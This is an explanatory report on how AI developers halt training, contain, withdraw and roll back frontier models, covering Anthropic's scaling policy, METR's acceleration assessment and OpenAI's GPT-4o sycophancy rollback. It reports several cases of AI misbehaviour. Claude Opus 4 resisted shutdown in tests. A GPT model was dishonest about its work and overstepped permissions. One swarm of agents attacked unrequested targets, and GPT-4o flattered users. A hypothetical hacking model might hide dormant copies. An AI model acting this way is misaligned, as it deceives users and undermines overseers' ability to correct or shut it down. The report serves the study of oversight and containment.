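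The approved list causes a different problem, because it keeps the customers whom wrong answers would harm most connected to a model that is giving wrong answers. In another of the paper's scenarios, users find ways around a model's filters, and its developer considers keeping approved customers connected but decides that attackers could hack their accounts. An approved list makes sense when the danger comes from other users and the model is working properly, but the night team doesn't yet know whether it has that kind of emergency.

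It is also unclear what the team's leader would shut down, and how. Taking the model off the market might rely on the same systems that Model D has just hacked. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists alternatives, including isolating the network, revoking credentials and stopping the model at the infrastructure level. CoSAI recommends disabling an agent's tools, which in this case could mean cutting off Model D's internet access hours before anyone understood the fault. It also recommends that investigators copy the evidence before containment. There might be no time for that during a hack, so the company should already have been saving logs where the model couldn't alter them.

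Model D has been online for a week, but nobody in the scenario looks for copies of it outside the company. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies on other devices, and argues that responders should eliminate the threat before they relax containment. For Model D, that would mean searching for copies before resuming any service.

### Why a company might hesitate

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that automated systems can fail faster than people can respond. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, whereas Model D misbehaves for about four hours before the emergency shutdown. Automatic limits would help. To reduce the harm from false alarms, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

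In some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths, and customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators may press the company to keep the model running. A careful company could also lose business to rivals that take more risks. After the Model D incident, the company asks other developers not to give internet access to any existing model trained with more than 70% as much computing power as Model D. Some would probably refuse to give up a valuable feature because of a fault in someone else's product.

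One suggestion is an insurance pool, like those run by shipowners, that would cover part of a developer's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The pool would need rules to stop companies from claiming without contributing their share. It could make a short shutdown affordable, but it wouldn't bring back customers who had permanently switched to a competitor.

The framework doesn't cover models whose weights are public, because O'Brien and colleagues consider its restrictions largely unenforceable for them. Cloud companies could still identify a customer running a dangerous model and shut the model down, since running a large model for many users takes a lot of computers, most of them in data centres. They couldn't stop someone who had enough hardware of their own.

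### How much companies have adopted

Adoption was slow at first. A December article in Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for such incidents but gave no further details. NVIDIA's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions rolling back or discontinuing a model and holding regular safety drills.

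The milder measures have since become ordinary business practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic has documented steps for slowing, suspending and terminating customers' access, and that Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms have procedures for retiring models. Amazon's procedure, which gives customers notice and help with moving to a replacement, is useful practice for a planned withdrawal, but Model D's customers would get no notice or help before the automatic limit cut them off.

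Laws that require companies to report incidents won't fill the gap. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, cautions against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes responses to AI incidents as still fragmented and sometimes improvised. The leaders and experts consulted for it ranked better playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. Gekker and colleagues want separate playbooks for developers, customers and regulators, with clear authority to take disruptive steps. They also want exercises to find gaps in the playbooks before companies adopt them widely.

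## Promises to halt training: Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Deployment corrections apply to models that already have customers. Several frontier developers have also promised to stop earlier, while a model is still in training, if it becomes more dangerous than their safeguards can handle. Anthropic made the best-known of these promises in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped much of it in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met one of the policy's thresholds, which tested the remaining commitments.

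### How to halt a run, and what it costs

Ending a training run takes a few commands, but leaving it in a state that people can investigate and later resume takes more care. Engineers tell the scheduling software to end the job. Large runs usually restart automatically after a crash, so the engineers also have to disable the restart, or the run may start again within minutes. If the model is learning by carrying out tasks with software tools, they have to shut down those tasks too.

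The last checkpoint should include the optimizer state, as well as a record of which data the model has already seen so that a resumed run doesn't repeat or skip any. Engineers then lock the checkpoint so that nobody can alter or copy it without permission, and testers examine the model on a separate, closely guarded set of machines. They can run the same tests on older checkpoints to find out roughly when a dangerous capability appeared. Some capabilities only show up after further training has taught the model to follow instructions, so a test that finds no dangerous capability in a half-trained model may not mean much.

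Someone then has to decide whether to resume, go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the training, wait for better safeguards, or abandon the model.

Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $14.4 million for three days of testing and $144 million for a 30-day wait. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The 30-day wait would therefore cost Anthropic less than one day's revenue, or about eight days' revenue if the run used ten times as many chips. These cost estimates are probably too high, since the company could use many of the chips to serve customers or run other experiments.

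The greater harm to the company comes from delaying its next model, and how much harm depends on what competitors do in the meantime. A three-day halt hardly matters, but a six-month halt could leave the company behind the leading developers. Most of the argument over Anthropic's policy has been about long pauses.

### The pause commitment and the promise of exercises

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying customers with existing models during one.

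Version 2, from October 2024, came closer to a shutdown plan. Anthropic promised to write procedures for pausing training if a model reached a capability threshold, responding to a security breach involving model weights, and dealing with severe jailbreaks, if necessary by restricting access to the model. It also said it would run exercises to make sure it was ready.

If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The company could use a quicker substitute, such as moving the model's weights to an isolated network, and would delete the weights if no substitute was good enough. It would also monitor new models during training and pause any run whose model had become as capable as the one it couldn't secure.

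Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve the substitutes without outside consent. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong discussion from before the 2026 rewrite, one critic called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading, because the text didn't strictly require a pause and the critic didn't expect the company to wait for sufficient safeguards.

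Anthropic had promised to pause until its safeguards met a standard, but it could also revise that standard. In May 2025, the month it first brought the third safety level into force, it changed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned, plausibly, that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people misusing a model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible.

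Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, omits the earlier promise to write and rehearse procedures for a pause. Its governance section now covers matters such as staff complaints, internal transparency and an annual third-party review. Anthropic may still hold the rehearsals, but the policy no longer commits it to them.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

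Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards for future models, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

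The policy itself relies mainly on a collective-action argument. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

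Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Karnofsky admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was committing itself irrevocably.

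Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that Anthropic had reserved this right but thought that using it ended an experiment in voluntary self-government. In his view, there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and outsiders could only choose whether to trust the company's leaders. He also cited Anthropic's own account of the policy's successes, in which the company says the old requirements pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological content. This is evidence that a promise can work even if the company is free to withdraw it.

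The collective-action argument is reasonable for a pause of many months but much weaker for a halt of a few days to find out why a model is behaving strangely. The company would fall only slightly behind, and a competitor's recklessness wouldn't make the company's own model any safer. The argument also gives Anthropic no reason to stop promising to rehearse, since exercises take few resources and give competitors no advantage.

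The argument could also become self-fulfilling. If every leading developer refuses to stop because the others won't, they may all continue even though each would prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic responded by making some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do.

### What could still stop a run

Appendix A of version 3.4 describes two situations in which Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment as needed. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

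In one situation, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe before it goes ahead. This requirement lasts only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead. In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions.

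If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

The commitments do not cover the most likely situation, a close race in which no developer can be sure how careful the others are. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of one developer and level with another whose safety work is mostly secret. It has no clear lead and no strong evidence about its competitors, so neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

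In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the situations in the appendix.

The seven questions show how the plan changed between the two versions.

| Question | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt? | A model in training matches one that the company can't yet secure | A highly capable model, together with a clear lead or strong evidence that competitors are safe |
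| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, but the board and a trust must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| What stops? | Training of models at least as capable as the unsecured one | "Development and deployment", as needed |
| Who depends on it? | Customers could move to a less capable model | No fallback specified |
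| What happens to the weights? | Isolated storage or, as a last resort, deletion | No special rule for a halted run |
| How does work resume? | The required security is in place | The company can make the safety case, or its lead is gone |
| Who checks? | A yearly outside review of procedure | The same, plus outside experts who review some of the company's risk reports |

The trust in the second row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic. Its approval is a real check, because executives under commercial pressure would be most tempted by an argument based on competitors' risks. But the approval applies to the company's risk reports, which come out every three to six months. The policy doesn't specify who may order a halt if an emergency arises at night during a training run, or who takes over if the chief executive is unavailable.

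### The threshold for faster AI research

AI models are doing more of the work of building their successors. If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, capabilities could outpace safeguards very quickly. Anthropic has a threshold that should detect the start of this process.

The company can meet it in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic might "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

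In the policy's example of doubling, a developer might in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and make its algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies its effective computing power by 3 × 3 = 9. At double that rate, it would make two years' progress in one, a multiple of 9 × 9 = 81.

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to achieve this. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, because 3 × 27 = 81. That is three ordinary years of progress on algorithms in a single year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 times the usual pace. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of those. On the simple assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with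 the square root of labour:

progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple progress with the same computers, a company would need 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This rough estimate suggests that the threshold gives a fairly late warning, because a company may already depend on AI for most of its research by the time overall progress has doubled.

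In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere and the overall pace of progress stayed the same. In that case, it said, there might be no reason to expect further acceleration. But a company in that position could depend on its models as much as one that met the threshold.

### METR's assessment and Anthropic's announcement

From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks looking for evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), its researchers examined internal results for released and unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration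 to AI assistance, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI than open-ended research. However, the published figures are only part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

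In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, which differs from two by less than any sensible margin of error. However, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

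Zinner also compared successive versions of Anthropic's stock market prospectus. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that it had already been late to notice one. On 9 November it published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, although it had not observed the doubling in current ones.

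Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A trigger based on expectations makes sense, because benchmark results reflect research that has already happened. But this one is difficult for outsiders to check, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen.

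### Did the policy require a halt?

Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to halt anything. The company's own plan for this threshold consists of five kinds of work:

- ambitious research projects on security
- complete records of important AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- systematic assessments of whether its models are pursuing dangerous goals
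- internal tests that find more jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for them
- risk reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer

Anthropic had finished some of it before the announcement. The company had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the jailbreak goal, which concerned chemical and biological weapons, as complete on 6 October.

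The records could be very useful in an emergency. If a model had tampered with its successor's training, investigators would need to know exactly what it had changed and which checkpoint came before the change. But the records would only help people decide whether to stop a run, without committing anyone to stop it.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should be able to make a strong case that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Because AI may by then do much of the safety analysis, the developer should also consider whether its models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard if other developers don't.

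The appendix could still have required a delay, but on the public evidence neither of its commitments applied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in September that AI was beginning to build its own successors across the industry, which makes it hard to argue that no competitor was close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and said that milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. These incidents make it hard to claim strong evidence that every competitor had the risks under control.

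Amodei instead proposed "pacing", which would give developers time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without requiring a halt to training. In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and called for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

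At the end of November, Amodei revealed a training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. So a company can delay training without a rule that forces it to. But customers, regulators and competitors can't tell from a voluntary delay when to expect another.

Critics doubt that a company in Anthropic's position should be making these decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's business plan depended on AI improving itself, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without this. If so, Anthropic has a commercial reason to pursue the capability for which a credible commitment to halt matters most.

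### What other developers have promised

Other companies' conditions for halting development differ considerably, and competitors come into them in several ways.

In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI made one of the clearer promises, which was to halt further development if a model reached the "Critical" level of capability before the company had worked out what safeguards that level needed. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

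In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company couldn't reduce. But the risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model could do the same damage, Meta's might no longer qualify, even though it would be just as dangerous.

Google DeepMind gave itself more choice. Under its 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework*, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company could pause development or deployment, or introduce further measures such as more precise tests. In 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

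Anthropic was therefore not unusual in making its promises depend on competitors. It was unusual in having first made a firmer one.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a way around the competitor problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. The developers would then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

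Suppose one of three leading developers finds that a half-trained model can break into well-defended computer networks. If that developer alone stops training for three months, its competitors gain three months on it. At the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic, that would equal six months of progress at the earlier pace. If the other two stop similar training runs, the developer that found the problem keeps its position and has much less reason to hide the result.

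Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Pausing could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only enforcement. Developers could sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. Or the law could require them to test and pause.

A competitor might not believe a developer who announces that everybody has to stop. A shared auditor could confirm the developer's result without revealing the model's details, and could check that the other developers had really stopped. Amodei has proposed evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company, who could do both. They could also provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's appendix calls for and that the company admits it often won't have.

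The ambiguity Anthropic ran into would be an even bigger problem for a group of companies. If a single company can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, three companies with money at stake will probably disagree. A false alarm would also halt training at all of them. Developers outside the agreement could keep training, which is why Amodei wants coordination with China as well as between American companies.

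Antitrust law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel, whatever their motives. Alaga and Schuett consider this one of the main difficulties, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

Anthropic has wavered on how far coordination should go. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company argued for a global agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, frontier model development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that it planned to bring governments, researchers and competitors together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. By November, Anthropic's chief executive had rejected a pause but still wanted the slowdown.

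A short, narrow pause might be easier to agree on than either. Developers could settle on one test, one auditor and a limit of perhaps two weeks, and ask competition authorities to approve the arrangement. At $4.8 million a day, two weeks of idle chips would cost each developer $67 million. They would need to agree before anyone fails the test, because afterwards each would know what it stood to lose.

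## Rolling back a model: OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025

A promise to halt training does not cover a model that customers are already using. If an earlier version behaved better, the developer can put it back into service with little effort from customers. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 after an update made it flatter its users. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

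### How the update got through

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers started from a base model that had been through the longest stage of training. They trained it on examples of ideal answers, then had it write its own answers, scored them, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combined several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

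The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI came to think that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, many of whom used it for personal advice.

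Automated tests before the release had gone well. So had an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". They were worried about its tone and style and didn't identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague warning and released the update.

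OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The decision was understandable, but the A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether users liked the model, and users like flattery.

### The rollback in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and had released it to everyone by Friday. It monitored reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This was quick because it did not alter the model's weights, and OpenAI believes it removed much of the harm.

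The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI needed that time to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

OpenAI therefore spent about twice as long recognising the fault as replacing the model. The fault was easy to recognise because anyone could see the flattery and many people complained about it. If a model gave useful help with a weapon, the fault would be harder to recognise, because the person who got the help wouldn't complain.

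OpenAI changed its release process afterwards. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for problems such as deception to track progress, and had not treated the results as grounds for stopping a release. The company promised to block future releases over bad behaviour, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also promised to test for flattery, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

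OpenAI seems to have kept its promise about blocking releases. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Stopping a model before release is far easier than rolling it back, because nobody outside the company relies on it yet.

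### What a rollback needs

*Model Rollback Velocity* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, explains why AI models often can't be rolled back the way ordinary software can. Rolling back ordinary software is fairly simple: engineers replace the new program with the old one, and the customers' data stays in a separate database. With AI models, customers' software may request a model by a general label, which the developer can point to a new version at any time. A customer who wants the old model back may find that it is no longer available at its old address. OpenAI uses such a label, "chat-latest", for the version of GPT-5.5 that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

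A developer can roll back a model only if it has kept the earlier version and knows exactly which one it is. "GPT-4o" was the name of a series of models, so an instruction to restore GPT-4o would have been ambiguous. The developer also needs the system prompt, settings and safety filters that were used with that version's weights, or it may restore an untested combination.

The earlier version must also run on the company's current systems. Its weights have to be loaded back onto chips that are running the new model, and the surrounding software may have changed. Some users will be halfway through a conversation or long task that the new model began, and the old model has to continue it, possibly with tools it wasn't trained to use. All this gets harder the longer the earlier version has been out of use. OpenAI's rollback took a day, even though the company had replaced the earlier version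 only days before.

After restoring the old version, a developer has to prevent the new one from being redeployed. During one outage at OpenAI, engineers restored service by undoing a faulty change to how requests were routed. But a bug had kept the deployment system from blocking the faulty settings, so an automated process reapplied them and caused a second outage. This only interrupted service, but if an automated process restored a dangerous model in the same way, users might not notice.

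The earlier version has to be safe too. It passed the tests used when it was released, but people have since had more time to find jailbreaks for it. Updates usually fix some problems even when they introduce others, and a rollback also undoes those fixes. A developer could choose its rollback version in advance and run every new safety test on both that version and the latest model. Otherwise it would have to test the earlier version during an emergency, or skip the testing.

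### When the earlier version has the same fault

The last condition, that the earlier version must not share the fault, is the hardest to meet. Even the April rollback met it only in part. According to CTV News, Altman had complained that "recent updates" made the model too sycophantic, and the plural suggests that the problem may have started before the update OpenAI removed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Any model that learns from human ratings could develop some of it, so an earlier version is likely to be sycophantic too, though less so.

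The fault may also lie outside the weights, as it did with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In August 2025, new software for running Opus 4.1 made some of its answers worse for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). Anthropic rolled the software back, then found that the older Opus 4 had the same problem, so switching to the older model wouldn't have helped.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users complained for weeks that it had got worse. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes in the product, none of which touched the weights:

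- On 4 March the company reduced how much the models reasoned by default, to make them faster. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the models' record of their own reasoning, so they forgot why they were doing things. The bug lasted 15 days.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction after four days.

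The third change, an instruction that applied to both Claude Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7, arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7. When Anthropic tested the instruction's effect, both models scored 3% lower on one evaluation. Anyone who noticed a decline that week would naturally have blamed the new model and gone back to Opus 4.6, which had the same instruction.

The company had trouble finding the causes because the three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general decline. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and many of its staff were using a different version of the tool from its customers. It has since promised that more staff will use the public version.

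OpenAI used a system prompt as its quick remedy, but a system prompt was also one of the faults at Anthropic. An instruction written late on a Sunday night is an untested change, so developers would be sensible to write and test a few emergency prompts beforehand.

| Question | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude Code, March and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered action? | A weekend of complaints and internal signals, with no fixed threshold | Weeks of complaints, then tests that isolated each cause |
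| Who decided? | The company, which named no individual | The company, which named no individual |
| What stopped? | The latest version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Two settings and a bug |
| Who depended on it? | 500 million weekly users, whose fallback was the earlier version | Programmers, who could raise the reasoning setting themselves but mostly didn't |
| What happened to the weights? | OpenAI put earlier ones back in service and didn't say what it did with the faulty ones | Nothing |
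| How did service resume? | It never stopped | It never stopped |
| Who checked? | Users, who could see the change in tone | Users, some of whom sent in examples that engineers could reproduce |

Rollback is least useful when the danger comes from the model's capabilities. GPT-4o's updates changed its later training, but a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first and longest stage. If successive versions share the same pre-training, an older version would have the same dangerous knowledge.

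Suppose testers discover a jailbreak that gets the current model to write a workable plan for attacking a water-treatment plant in 40% of attempts. They try it on the previous version, where it works 35% of the time, and on the one before that, where it works 5% of the time. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

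1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success comes to 99.4% against the current model and 98.7% against the previous one, so rolling back one version would barely help. Going back two versions would still leave the attacker a 40% chance and give customers a much weaker model. The developer would do better to block the jailbreak, restrict who can use the model or withdraw it, as happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a government order.

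Developers who keep several older versions ready can quickly find out whether a rollback would fix a fault by testing each version in turn, as they would test old checkpoints after halting a run. If they find a version without the fault, they have a candidate for the rollback and a good clue about which change caused the fault. If every version has it, they know not to spend a day on a rollback.

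### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users had no warning, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and some were distraught. One wrote in a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman said the model would return, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

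Three months earlier, OpenAI had written that one of its biggest lessons from the April episode was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but it had not prepared those users for losing the model.

OpenAI (2026) later explained their reasons. Some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the model people had grown attached to was known for its people-pleasing style. Some users liked a milder form of the behavior that OpenAI had treated as a fault in April.

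The people a model harms by agreeing with them may fight hardest to keep it, which complicates a shutdown plan. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o in August for safety reasons, and might have refused to restore it if it had. But a company that withdraws a popular model in an emergency should expect a similar protest, and may be unable to publish its full reason without showing attackers how to exploit the fault. It would help to decide in advance what to tell users and who has the authority to refuse their demands to restore the model.

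The second attempt to retire GPT-4o was more careful. OpenAI first made newer models warmer and let users choose among several styles. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Among 500 million users, that would be half a million people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still reach the model through the API after that date, so the withdrawal was only partial.

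OpenAI has since allowed some overlap between models. When it replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default in May 2026, it let paying subscribers keep the old model for three months, Quartz reported. The overlap gives people time to adjust and keeps the previous version running, so the company could quickly switch back to it. After three months, OpenAI loses that ability unless it keeps the old model ready internally.

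### Keeping retired models

A developer can't roll back to a model it has deleted. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on.

Anthropic gave four reasons for not deleting retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. More speculatively, the models themselves might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and when testers left it no acceptable way to object, it sometimes turned to harmful ones. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less alarming if it doesn't mean deletion.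 That is plausible, but the company offered no evidence that the promise changes how its models behave.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomed the promise as going further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he also wanted practical ways to keep old models accessible. Storing weights costs little, but the cost of keeping models in service grows roughly in proportion to their number, according to Anthropic. The company has therefore kept only one retired model available so far. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to developers on request, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

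To roll back to an older model, a developer has to get its stored weights running again. Anthropic serves Opus 3, which dates from March 2024, to a limited audience, so its engineers have to keep a two-year-old model working on current systems. The company could learn more about restoring models by occasionally taking one out of storage, timing how long it takes to answer its first request, and running the latest safety tests on it. A drawback of Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is that it covers models that turn out to be dangerous, and people disagree about whether a developer should keep those at all.

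## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

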